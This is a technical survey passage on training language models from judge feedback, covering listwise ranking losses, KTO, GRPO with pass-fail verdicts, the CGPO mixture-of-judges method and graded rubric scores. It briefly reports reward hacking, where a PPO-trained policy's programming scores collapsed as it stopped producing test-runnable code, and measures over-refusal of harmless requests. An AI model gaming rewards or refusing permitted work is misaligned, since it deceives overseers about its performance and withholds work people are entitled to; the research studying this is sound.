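Liu and colleagues first trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons. The policy, T5-large with 770 million parameters, wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the reward model compared every pair. Each answer's label was its average probability of winning. They then trained the policy on these fixed lists, using different losses in different runs.

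The tasks were summarizing forum posts and answering requests in a dialogue. The table gives each policy's win rate, in percent, against the datasets' reference answers. The two evaluators were the reward model that had supplied the labels and the large PaLM 2.

| Loss | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error on each label | 49.43 | 39.94 | 57.55 | 21.97 |
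| Cross-entropy on each label | 64.14 | 49.28 | 71.35 | 25.72 |
| DPO on all pairs | 88.52 | 67.09 | 91.11 | 44.80 |
| Plackett-Luce | 88.27 | 67.13 | 90.61 | 43.25 |
| Lambda loss | 90.60 | 68.26 | 92.60 | 47.90 |

The PaLM 2 columns are the better evidence, because the reward model was also used to choose which checkpoint of each policy to keep. The last three rows there have 95% confidence intervals of about ±1 point. The lambda loss is clearly ahead on dialogue, but its 1.2-point lead on summaries could be due to chance. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, it led DPO by 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 on dialogue.

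In these tests, fitting the whole ranking at once with Plackett-Luce did no better than splitting it into pairs.

The two losses that fit each label separately did much worse, although this may be due to how they use the labels rather than the labels themselves. The squared-error loss pulls each β log( π / π₀ ) toward a label between 0 and 1. Since no label is negative, no answer's target probability is lower than its starting probability, even for the worst of the eight.

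Human raters saw one answer from each of the three leading policies. On summaries, they preferred the lambda policy's answer in 40% of cases, the DPO policy's in 19% and the Plackett-Luce policy's in 16%. On dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. The rest were ties. The average quality ratings for summaries were closer, at 3.80, 3.63 and 3.67 out of 5.

Longer lists helped most of the methods, but only the lambda loss gave steadily better results as the lists grew. Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the lambda weight by holding either the difference in gain or the difference in position constant. Either change made the results worse.

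These results don't test rankings alone, because the lambda loss also had access to graded labels. A smaller experiment used human rankings of three answers from the OpenAssistant dataset, with no reward model. Models trained with the lambda loss won 27.10% of comparisons with the reference answers, compared with 25.48% for DPO on pairs and 23.54% for Plackett-Luce. The validation set had only 155 prompts, so the lambda loss led DPO by just two or three prompts. The evidence that weighting pairs helps is therefore weak when the judge supplies only an order, though it is reasonably good when the labels are graded.

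### Twenty-one pairs, one mistake

A ranking of seven answers gives 21 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent. Seven answers have 5,040 possible orders, so a ranking conveys at most 12.3 bits, while 21 separate comparisons could convey up to 21 bits.

The errors are connected too. If the judge puts the best of seven answers last and ranks the other six correctly, all six pairs with the best answer are wrong and the other 15 are right. If each pair is counted as a separate label, the judge appears to err 29% of the time, about the error rate of the PaLM 2 judge in online DPO.

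The effect on training is worse than that rate suggests. At the start of DPO, each pair pushes its preferred answer up and the other down by β / 2. If the 21 pairs had independent errors at the same rate, the best answer would still be pushed up by 1.3β on average, because most of its pairs would be right. The single misplacement instead pushes it down by 3β. Plackett-Luce doesn't avoid the problem, since it pushes the best answer down by 1.59β when it is ranked last, compared with up by 0.86β when it is ranked first.

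OpenAI ran into another consequence when it trained InstructGPT, an early model fine-tuned on human feedback (Ouyang et al., 2022). Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers split the rankings into pairs to train a reward model. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit within a single pass, since each answer appeared in several pairs and so in several updates. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt in the same update and averaging their losses. The reward model then had to process each answer only once. A misplaced answer still flips all its pairs, but a prompt with nine answers no longer counts six times as much as one with four.

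In 2023, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao mathematically compared fitting a reward model to whole rankings with splitting the rankings into pairs. They found that if judges follow the Plackett-Luce model, both methods lead to the right scores with enough data, but fitting the whole ranking uses the data more efficiently. Zhu and colleagues applied the whole-ranking method in building Starling-7B, an open chat model. GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt, and they trained the reward model on the Plackett-Luce probability of each ranking. The reward model then supplied scores for reinforcement learning, so the policy never trained directly on the rankings.

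Researchers still use Plackett-Luce this way. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits model-generated rankings with a simple version in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of features from a rubric. For Gemma and Qwen, the resulting scores agreed with those of neural reward models about as well as the neural reward models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for GPT-OSS, the third model studied.

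### One call for the whole list

LiPO got its labels by comparing every pair of answers, so it saved no comparisons. A judge can avoid these comparisons by ranking the whole list in one call. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to do this. It reads a principle, such as a preference for clear and concise language, along with the prompt and all the answers. It reasons briefly, gives each answer a score from 1 to 5, and lists the answers from best to worst.

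For ten answers, comparing every pair takes 45 calls, and the judge reads each answer nine times. Scoring the answers separately takes ten calls. RewardAnything evaluates all ten in one call and reads each answer once. That call can still be slow if the list is long, because the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of answers.

Yu and colleagues trained the judge with GRPO. The reward depended mainly on how well the judge's scores and ranking matched the consensus of four larger language models. It penalized misordering two answers of very different quality more than misordering two similar ones, so the judge's training did take distances into account. The training set contained about 4,000 lists, which the paper describes as equivalent to 173,000 preference pairs. By the argument above, it is equivalent to far fewer independent pairs.

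On RABench, a benchmark of 1,002 lists that the researchers built in a similar way and had people check, the judge put 81.9% of pairs in the right order, and GPT-4.1 put 82.5%. At that rate, a ranking of ten answers has about eight of its 45 pairs in the wrong order. When Yu and colleagues trained the judge on pairs instead of lists, its accuracy was 73.2%, barely above the 71.3% that Qwen3-8B scored without training. That is a large difference, but some of it may come from testing a judge on lists after training it on pairs.

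They also used the judge to train a policy, another copy of Qwen3-8B, on 2,000 prompts about safety with a single principle. Under this principle, the policy should refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives, and not refuse harmless requests. For comparison, they trained a second policy in the same way with a Skywork reward model, which scores one answer at a time.

The policy trained with RewardAnything refused slightly fewer harmless requests than either the original model or the Skywork-trained policy. It still refused most harmful ones, but more of its refusals were warm and offered an alternative. GPT-4.1 also judged the RewardAnything policy's MT-Bench answers better than those of the other two models.

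This shows that a policy can learn from a judge that ranks in one call, but it is little evidence that the ranking was responsible. Skywork's reward model had learned its preferences from a fixed dataset, while RewardAnything received a principle describing the exact behavior the researchers wanted. RewardAnything also outputs scores, so a judge that gave the same scores without ranking might have trained the policy equally well.

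### When the order of the prompt matters

Position bias also affects judges that read whole lists. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this bias lowers accuracy in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, using 300 questions from the factuality part of RewardBench 2. Each question had four answers, and they counted how often the judge gave the best one the top score.

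The PCFJudge method shows the judge the same four answers in seven different orders. It then combines the scores, the ranks, the number of times each answer came first, and a small bonus for answers that express appropriate uncertainty.

| Method | Calls per question | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One order, once | 1 | 86.00% | 86.33% |
| One order, seven times | 7 | 86.00% | 86.67% |
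| Three orders | 3 | 89.33% | 87.00% |
| Seven orders | 7 | 89.33% | 88.00% |
| Seven orders, three runs averaged | 21 | 91.33% | 89.67% |

Repeating the same order barely helped, so the gain comes from changing the order, not the extra calls. The last row is the paper's main result. For GPT-5.4, the method corrected 21 wrong choices and changed 5 right ones to wrong, which is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.0025). For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it corrected 17 and changed 7 to wrong, which could more easily be luck (p = 0.064).

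The way the method combined the results made little difference. With seven orders, using only the ranks gave 89.00% and 88.00% for the two judges, and using only the first places gave 89.00% and 88.33%.

Most of the errors persisted across all seven orders. If a judge with 86% accuracy made independent errors, a majority vote over seven orders would be right 99% of the time. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that errors by the same model on the same answers are probably correlated, and their results support this. Position explains perhaps a quarter of GPT-5.4's mistakes in the matched test and a smaller share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The rest seem to come from the judge's assessment of the answers themselves.

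In training, a developer could shuffle each list once before the judge reads it, as RewardAnything's software does. Position bias would remain in any single ranking, but it would become noise that averages out over many prompts. This takes less compute than having the judge read every list in seven orders, which would give up much of the saving over pairwise comparison. With seven orders and a group of eight, the judge would read each answer seven times, as often as when it compares all pairs in one order. It would write less reasoning, though, because it would need 7 calls instead of 28.

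### Missing rankings and longer lists

Small judges often produce output that a program can't read, which makes it useless. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters on lists of four answers from RewardBench 2. The task was easier than a full ranking because the judge only had to explain its choice and give the index of the best answer.

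On average, 69.1% of the outputs contained a usable choice, ranging from 43.5% for the Qwen3 models to 99.2% for Mistral. If unusable outputs count as errors, the judges were right 21.0% of the time, worse than the 25% they would get by guessing. Among usable outputs, they were right 34.3% of the time, and the Qwen3 models were the most accurate family at 50.0%.

Fixing the format would not recover all the lost outputs. Wang and colleagues found that in many of them the judge had declared a tie, hedged, or written that it lacked the knowledge to decide. Prompt wording also affected accuracy more for lists than for other formats. With Llama 3 models, three versions of the list prompt gave accuracies of 21.9%, 18.2% and 19.2%. Their standard deviation was 1.56 points, compared with about 0.7 for separate scores and for pairs.

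Larger judges may have this problem too. Yu and colleagues report both the share of pairs that each judge ordered correctly and Kendall's τ, which is the share ordered correctly minus the share ordered incorrectly. GPT-4.1 ordered 82.5% of pairs correctly. If it ordered the rest incorrectly, its τ would be 0.65, which matches the reported value. Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 72.8% correctly, which would give a τ of about 0.46 on the same assumption, but the reported value is 0.60. The two figures are consistent if about one pair in seven was neither right nor wrong, because the judge either scored the answers equally or returned no usable ranking. The same calculation gives about one pair in ten for Qwen3-8B.

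A failed call also loses more data when it covers a whole list. If 5% of calls fail, a judge that ranks ten answers in one call leaves 5% of groups with no signal. A judge that scores each answer separately loses at least one score in 40% of groups, but the other answers in those groups can still be used. RewardAnything's training partly addresses this by rewarding the judge for valid output that covers all the answers and for scores that agree with its ranking. Without that reward, its accuracy on RABench fell from 81.9% to 78.5%.

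There is less evidence on the length of the list. Wang and colleagues had five small judges pick the best of up to 16 answers from the same policy. A good judge should make better picks when it has more answers to choose from, and even random picks shouldn't get worse on average. But the judges that read whole lists and those that compared pairs sometimes made worse picks as the number of answers grew, so they were sometimes favoring worse answers, not just guessing. Scoring each answer separately worked better than either method. Length may have contributed, since 16 answers of up to 2,048 tokens each can add up to nearly 33,000 tokens. But the answers were also very similar, as they are in a GRPO group, and the pairwise judges struggled without reading a long list.

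## Training on pass-fail verdicts

A judge that reads one answer at a time doesn't have to process a long list of answers. Its simplest output is a yes or a no, which is what TRL's binary judge returns. The verdict doesn't depend on any other answer, so a policy can learn from prompts that have only one answer each.

### A reference point in place of a rejected answer

DPO can't use single verdicts, because its loss needs a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) replace the rejected answer with a reference point. They named their method Kahneman-Tversky optimization after the psychologists behind prospect theory, which holds that people judge uncertain outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly.

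For an answer y, let r = log( π(y) / π₀(y) ), which is positive if the policy has become more likely to write y than the reference model is. The reference point z is the average of r over the policy's own answers. It is also the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has drifted. The loss for one answer is

λ₁ ( 1 − σ( β(r − z) ) ) if the label is "desirable"

λ₀ ( 1 − σ( β(z − r) ) ) if the label is "undesirable"

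where λ₁ and λ₀ are weights, both 1 by default. A gradient step raises the log-probability of a desirable answer and lowers that of an undesirable one. With u for β(r − z), the size of the push is λβ · σ(u) · σ(−u), which is β / 4 at the start of training.

A policy could raise r for desirable answers by making all similar text more likely, but this would also raise the reference point z. With β at 0.1 and r at 10, a desirable answer has a loss of 0.27 if z is 0, but if z is also 10, the loss stays at its starting value of 0.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the policy must therefore learn what specifically makes an answer desirable. However, the gradient treats z as a constant, so z only changes how much each answer counts.

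Computing z exactly would require new samples from the policy at every step. The method instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to another prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased but takes little compute.

### Weights for unbalanced labels

A policy that passes 90% of the time produces nine desirable answers for every undesirable one, so with equal weights the passes would dominate training. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights λ₁ and λ₀ so that the ratio (λ₁ × number of desirable answers) / (λ₀ × number of undesirable answers) is between 1 and 1.5. For this policy, if λ₁ is 1, λ₀ should be between 6 and 9.

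They found this range by experiment, and it puts slightly more weight on rewarding good answers than on penalizing bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest the reverse.

The researchers also used the weights to check whether KTO was benefiting from labels that came from preference pairs. They discarded 90% of the desirable answers from a dataset and kept all the undesirable ones, so most undesirable answers no longer had a preferred counterpart. With λ₁ raised to 13.33 to offset the imbalance, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model still did better than the same model trained with DPO on the full set of pairs.

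### KTO against DPO

One comparison started from a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B and used UltraFeedback, a dataset of synthetic feedback. One version of KTO used only one answer from each pair, which halved the data.

| Benchmark | Before | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
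| MMLU, general knowledge | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval, programming | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |

KTO's advantage is large on the two reasoning benchmarks and negligible on the others. Some of that advantage comes from the reference point, z. Without z, the score fell to 49.5 on GSM8K and 49.0 on BIG-Bench Hard.

GPT-4 also compared the trained models' answers with the answers in the dataset. When the researchers skipped the usual supervised stage, KTO beat DPO on Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, though the difference was significant only at 7 and 30 billion. With the supervised stage, the two methods were about equal. On the Pythia models, an older family, they did not differ significantly.

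In another test, on human feedback from OpenAssistant, KTO trained on one answer per prompt won 63.1% of comparisons and DPO won 60.0%. Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of about 3.7 points either way, so KTO roughly matched DPO with 72% less data but did not clearly beat it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues created all the verdicts in these datasets by splitting preference pairs, labeling every chosen answer desirable and every rejected one undesirable. In the earlier example, splitting the pair A and B would label B undesirable even though its quality is 8. They call this labeling assumption naive and expect a better conversion to help. The experiments show that a policy can learn well from unpaired labels, but they don't compare training on a judge's verdicts with training on the same judge's comparisons.

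### Why the weaker label can do better

Part of the explanation is how each loss treats answers to which the policy assigns very low probability. A DPO pair with a margin of −5 has almost twice the weight it had at the start of training, while a desirable answer with u at −5 has only 2.7% of its starting weight under KTO. KTO's low weight helps if the label is a mistake. If the answer is correct but hard to learn, the policy fails to learn it, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes through the data to compensate. They expect DPO to do better when preferences contain little noise and few contradictions.

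The KTO paper also proves that DPO and KTO can handle contradictory labels differently. Suppose 60% of labels prefer answer A to answer B, and β is 0.1. The optimal DPO policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by about 58. If the reference model was 100 times as likely to write B, the DPO policy will still write B more often. KTO's updates always raise A relative to B when desirable and undesirable examples have equal weight.

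The proof compares DPO's final policy with the direction of KTO's updates. This makes KTO look slightly better than it should, because DPO's updates also favor A until they reach their target. KTO has no such target. If a judge passes an answer with probability q, KTO's average update is proportional to 2q − 1, and its sign never changes while z stays fixed. KTO therefore keeps moving the policy toward the majority verdict without limit, although the updates become very small, and the judge's reliability affects only how fast the policy moves.

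Other researchers have since adapted KTO's loss to new settings. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to models that don't generate text from left to right, and *MR-Align* (2025) uses it to make reasoning models more factual. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it for programming. *SLIME* (2026) repeats the claim that KTO can match or exceed DPO without paired data. However, adopting the loss doesn't test it, and the comparisons above all come from KTO's inventors.

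### When all the verdicts agree

KTO can learn from eight passing answers to one prompt because it compares each answer with a reference point, z. GRPO compares the answers with one another, so it gets no signal from a group whose verdicts are all the same. If each answer passes independently with probability p, all n answers in a group get the same verdict with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Pass rate on the prompt | Uniform groups of 8 | Uniform groups of 16 |
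| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% |

The figures for pass rates of 10% and 1% are the same as for 90% and 99%. Larger groups help, but not much once the policy almost always passes.

The pass rate in the table applies to a single prompt, and an average over many prompts can be misleading. If a policy passes 99% of the time on half the prompts and 1% of the time on the other half, its overall pass rate is 50%, yet 92% of its groups of eight are uniform. A developer who wants a signal from most groups needs prompts of medium difficulty for the current policy, and which prompts qualify will change as the policy improves.

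When nearly all the answers in a group get the same verdict, GRPO weights the exception heavily. If one answer in eight fails, its advantage is −2.65, while each of the others gets +0.38. This is useful if the failure is real, but if the judge made a mistake, GRPO strongly discourages a good answer.

### What a judge's errors cost

A judge can fail a good answer or pass a bad one. Its true positive rate is the share of good answers it passes, and its true negative rate is the share of bad answers it fails. With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected gap between a good answer and a bad one is

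true positive rate + true negative rate − 1

The gap between a judge's pass rates on good and bad answers is 1 for a perfect judge. A judge that passes 95% of good answers and fails 80% of bad ones has a gap of 0.75. If the pass rate on good answers and the fail rate on bad ones add up to 1, as they do for a judge that passes everything, the gap is zero. If they add up to less than 1, the gap is negative and training favors bad answers.

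GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't restore the lost signal. In a large group with equal numbers of good and bad answers, the average advantage of the good answers exceeds that of the bad ones by 2 with a perfect judge, but by only 1.52 with the judge that has a gap of 0.75.

The same error rates do more damage when good answers are rare. If 5% of the policy's answers are good, this judge passes nearly all of them, but it also passes a fifth of the bad ones. The average update still favors good answers, but about four out of five of the answers it reinforces are bad.

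Judge errors also add noise to groups whose answers are all of the same quality. If all eight answers are good and the judge passes each with probability 0.95, it fails at least one in 34% of groups. Such groups should give GRPO no training signal, but the errors create a strong signal against a good answer.

All of this assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the answers' content. A judge that reliably passes one kind of bad answer is worse than one that errs at random, because the policy can learn to write that kind of answer.

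### Verdicts as constraints

A verdict can be just one part of the reward. In *The Perfect Blend*, a paper from Meta, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) use verdicts to decide which answers can earn a reward from a reward model. They call their method constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO) and its set of judges a mixture of judges.

Some judges are programs that compare a final answer with the known one, run code through unit tests, or check whether a response follows instructions such as a required number of paragraphs. The rest are language models that look for unsafe content, factual errors, or refusals of harmless requests. Each language model compares the probabilities of its positive and negative tokens and returns the more likely one as its verdict. Developers choose different judges for each type of task, based on the reward model's known weaknesses.

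Xu and colleagues give an example of a reward model scoring a wrong answer above a correct one. The policy was asked to simplify a product of fractions equal to −15. The reward model gave 4.75 to an answer that reached 15 and 4.59 to one that reached −15. A program that checks the final number would not make this mistake.

Another of their examples shows that checking by eye is unreliable too. Two answers were programs to test whether a number is a perfect cube. The reward model preferred one that looked the number up in a long list with several errors, and the researchers labeled the other high quality. But that program takes a square root where it needs a cube root, so the only cubes it accepts are 0, 1 and 8. Good unit tests would have failed both programs.

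For each prompt, the policy writes one or more answers and every relevant judge evaluates them. An answer that fails any judge counts as a violation. The main version of CGPO, called CRPG, then computes a reward in four steps:

1. It compares the reward model's score for the answer with its score for a fixed baseline answer to the same prompt. The logistic function of the difference gives a number between 0 and 1.
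2. It sets this number to 0 if the answer violates a constraint.
3. It reduces the reward as the answer becomes more probable under the policy than under the reference model, down to zero at a set limit.
4. It subtracts the average reward of the whole batch.

Suppose the four answers A, B, C and D make up a batch, and the reward model overrates C, so the scores in the first step are 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2. Ignoring the third step, the final values without judges are +0.15, +0.05, +0.25 and −0.45, so C gets the strongest reinforcement. If the judges fail C and D, the values become +0.43, +0.33, −0.38 and −0.38. The verdicts remove the reward model's worst mistake but preserve the difference between its scores for A and B.

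A second version, CODPO, uses the same verdicts to choose a pair of answers for DPO. The chosen answer is the highest-scoring one that passes, and the rejected answer is the lowest-scoring one that fails. If every answer passes, the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected answer. A third version, CRRAFT, trains only on the highest-scoring answer that passes.

### The price of unanimity

Requiring every judge to pass an answer is strict. If five independent judges each pass a good answer 95% of the time, all five pass it only 77% of the time, so nearly a quarter of good answers get a reward of zero.

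This might be acceptable if all five judges looked for the same flaw, because a bad answer would have to get past each of them, but CGPO's judges look for different flaws. Suppose an answer breaks one rule, the judge for that rule misses it 20% of the time, and the other four judges pass it at their usual 95%. It gets through 16% of the time, so the expected gap between it and a good answer is 0.61, compared with 0.75 when only the relevant judge is used. Adding a judge therefore catches a new kind of failure but weakens the signal about the others.

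CGPO uses only the judges that suit the task, which reduces the number of good answers it wrongly rejects. If two judges each pass 95% of good answers and err independently, about 90% of good answers pass both. The rule-based judges also make mistakes, such as failing a correct mathematical result because it is in the wrong format. Xu and colleagues accept these errors and suggest that penalizing such answers may teach the policy to follow formatting instructions.

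### What the judges prevented

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on five kinds of task, including general chat, harmful requests, and mathematics and programming. They compared CGPO with DPO and with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, which used a reward model but no judges. All figures are percentages, and lower is better in the last two rows.

| Measure | DPO | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
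| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2, general chat | 16.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 18.3 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| MATH | 45 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| HumanEval, no examples in the prompt | 59 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| MBPP, programming, no examples | 49 | 0.2 | 63 | 57 | 51 |
| MBPP, four examples | 60 | 62 | 62 | 58 | 55 |
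| Unsafe answers | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 17 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

PPO's programming scores collapsed only when the prompt contained no worked examples. Xu and colleagues describe the collapse as severe reward hacking. With four examples, the same policy scored 66% and 62%, so it could still program. It had probably stopped presenting its code in a form that the tests could run.

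PPO also used a single reward model for all the tasks, while CGPO used three, so the table alone can't show that the judges made the difference. A further experiment shows that they did, by removing every judge from CRPG and changing nothing else. After about 180 training steps, CRPG's scores on programming problems given without examples fell much as PPO's had. Its mathematics scores still rose, but by less than with the judges.

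This is good evidence for judges that check answers against tests or known results. The evidence for the language-model judges is weaker, because the experiment without judges reported results only for mathematics and programming. The rate of refusing harmless requests ranged from 4% to 24% across the three versions of CGPO, even though all three used the same judges, so how the algorithm uses a verdict seems to matter about as much as having one. CRPG had the fewest refusals but the most unsafe answers, so the constraints didn't remove the trade-off between the two.

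The paper's summary reports that CGPO gained 7.4% over PPO on AlpacaEval 2, but in the table the gain is 1.1 points for CRPG and 18.4 for CRRAFT. Later research has reused the method. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), for example, describes CGPO as background for its work on models that correct their own reasoning. The experiment without the judges remains the most direct evidence of their effect.

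### A floor under the comparison

The main argument for using pass-fail verdicts, even when a judge could produce a full ranking, is that they let the judge reject every answer. If all four answers are dangerous, a ranking still places one of them first.

When rewards have more than two levels, GRPO can reinforce failed answers. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang et al., 2025) points out that a failed answer gets a positive advantage whenever its reward is above the group's average. In one early batch of GRPO training, 18% of the answers had failed and still received positive advantages. Verdicts of 1 and 0 prevent this, because a failed answer's reward of 0 is never above the average.

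Their remedy is to stop the baseline from falling below a pass mark. Instead of the group's mean m, CoRPO subtracts the larger of m and the lowest reward that counts as correct. For answers with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a pass mark of 5, the advantages before any division by the standard deviation are:

| Score | GRPO | CoRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | +1.5 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.5 | −2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −3 |
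| 1 | −1.5 | −4 |

Once the group's mean exceeds the pass mark, the two methods are identical, and good answers compete with better ones.

The change is smaller than it looks in the table. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't alter the expected policy gradient, and subtracting the group's mean only shrinks it slightly. On a prompt where every answer fails, both methods therefore push the policy in the same direction on average, from worse failures toward less bad ones. The individual updates do differ, because CoRPO never makes a sampled failure more likely in its own update. Garg and colleagues argue that this keeps the policy from settling too early on a few familiar answers.

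They tested the idea on a policy that was learning to be a judge. It read a question with two candidate solutions and rated its confidence in each. Its reward depended on how much higher it rated the correct solution than the other. They trained Qwen3-8B separately on programming and mathematics, then tested each policy on both subjects. The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts.

| Training subject | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
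| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | Programming | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Programming | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Programming | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the subject it trained on and slightly better on the other. Garg and colleagues conclude that it learns more general reasoning. The differences are at most 1.6 points, and one of the two gains is only 0.2, so the results are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. They do suggest that the floor lowers performance very little.

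Pass-fail verdicts require a pass mark, however. In this experiment the mark was obvious, because the policy either rated the correct solution higher or it didn't. For an essay scored out of ten, the developer has to decide which score counts as acceptable.

### Two answers that both pass

The usual objection to pass-fail verdicts is that they don't distinguish an adequate answer from an excellent one. This hardly matters in arithmetic, but a policy trained only on verdicts earns no additional reward for better essays once it reliably passes.

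CGPO addresses the objection by using judges to mark which answers are acceptable and a separate reward model to score those that pass. A judge that compares or ranks the passing answers could replace the reward model. In either case, the second evaluator's weaknesses still affect how passing answers are rewarded, and the policy can exploit any flaw that no constraint covers.

Another approach is to divide the reward from a verdict among the answer's tokens. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that returns True or False for each criterion in a rubric. When the verdict is True, the method measures how much each token of the answer contributed to it, using the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the judge). It then divides the criterion's reward among the tokens in proportion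 to the exponentials of these contributions.

On ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 68.9 with this method and 65.9 with ordinary GRPO. The judge was a frozen copy of the policy from before training, so the gain didn't come from a stronger model.

Spreading the reward across an answer's tokens doesn't show which of two passing answers is better, because the tokens' rewards still add up to the same total. It also doesn't show where an answer went wrong, since a failed criterion gives every token zero. It can also produce a misleading signal when the judge gives every answer in a group the same verdicts, because each token's advantage depends on the reward still to come, which shrinks toward the end of the answer. If every answer meets every criterion and no criterion carries a penalty, early tokens get positive advantages and late tokens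 get negative ones.

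## Pass-fail verdicts compared with graded scores

Graded scores let a judge distinguish between two passing answers, but a finer scale also gives it more ways to be wrong. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this trade-off by training the same policies on pass-fail verdicts and on graded scores.

### One rubric, two ways to mark it

In this experiment, each prompt has its own rubric, and the judge checks one criterion per call. In one version it returns true or false. In the other it returns a whole number from 0 to 10, where 10 means that the answer fully satisfies the criterion. The reward is a weighted sum over the criteria:

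r = ( w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … ) / ( sum of the positive weights )

Here w is a criterion's weight and v is the judge's result for it, which is 1 or 0 for a verdict and the score divided by 10 for a graded score. Criteria that describe flaws have negative weights.

Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. With pass-fail verdicts, an answer that meets the first and third earns 0.7. If the judge instead scores the same answer 8, 4 and 10 out of 10 on the three criteria, it earns (4 + 1.2 + 2) / 10 = 0.72. Although each verdict is binary, the total reward from verdicts can take seven different values with these weights. An answer that meets only the first criterion still ties with one that meets only the other two, since both earn 0.5.

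Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical or scientific questions, with answers in groups of eight. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model not used in training, then scored the policies on four test sets.

### Ties and uniform groups

Two statistics measure how finely a reward separates the answers in a group. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs with identical rewards, averaged over all groups. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every answer has the same reward. These groups provide no training signal for GRPO.

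Zhang and colleagues give the example of a group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. The six equal rewards make 15 tied pairs out of 28, a tie rate of 53.6%. GRPO still uses this group because its rewards aren't all equal. The six tied answers each get an advantage of +0.47, the answer with a reward of 0.6 gets −0.28, and the answer with a reward of 0 gets −2.56.

With true-false verdicts, the tie rate ranged from 26% to 38% across the eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and the uniformity rate ranged from 3% to 8%. These uniformity rates are low because each reward combines several verdicts. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that with one binary reward per answer, 18.34% of groups of eight contained only zeros. Graded scores lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations and the uniformity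 rate in seven.

### What the finer scale did for the policies

The table gives each policy's test scores as percentages. The first number is the result after training on verdicts, and the second is the result after training on graded scores.

| Policy and judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, weaker judge | 14.0 / 13.9 | 26.6 / 25.5 | 37.1 / 40.0 | 30.2 / 33.3 |
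| Qwen2.5-1.5B, stronger judge | 15.8 / 16.4 | 28.0 / 28.5 | 38.3 / 40.2 | 33.4 / 34.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, weaker judge | 26.0 / 25.2 | 31.3 / 31.5 | 55.8 / 55.5 | 51.6 / 50.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, stronger judge | 26.1 / 26.9 | 32.1 / 32.6 | 55.7 / 58.9 | 52.2 / 52.0 |

Graded scores had the higher mean in 10 of the 16 comparisons, 7 of 8 with the stronger judge but only 3 of 8 with the weaker one. Most of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. Only five are larger than both of the reported standard deviations, and four of those favor graded scores.

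With the stronger judge, switching from verdicts to graded scores raised the policies' scores by 1.1 points on average. Replacing the weaker judge with the stronger one while keeping verdicts also raised them by 1.1 points. In a further check with 7-billion-parameter models as both policy and judge, graded scores did better on three of four tests. Those figures come from the best checkpoint of each run and have no reported spread.

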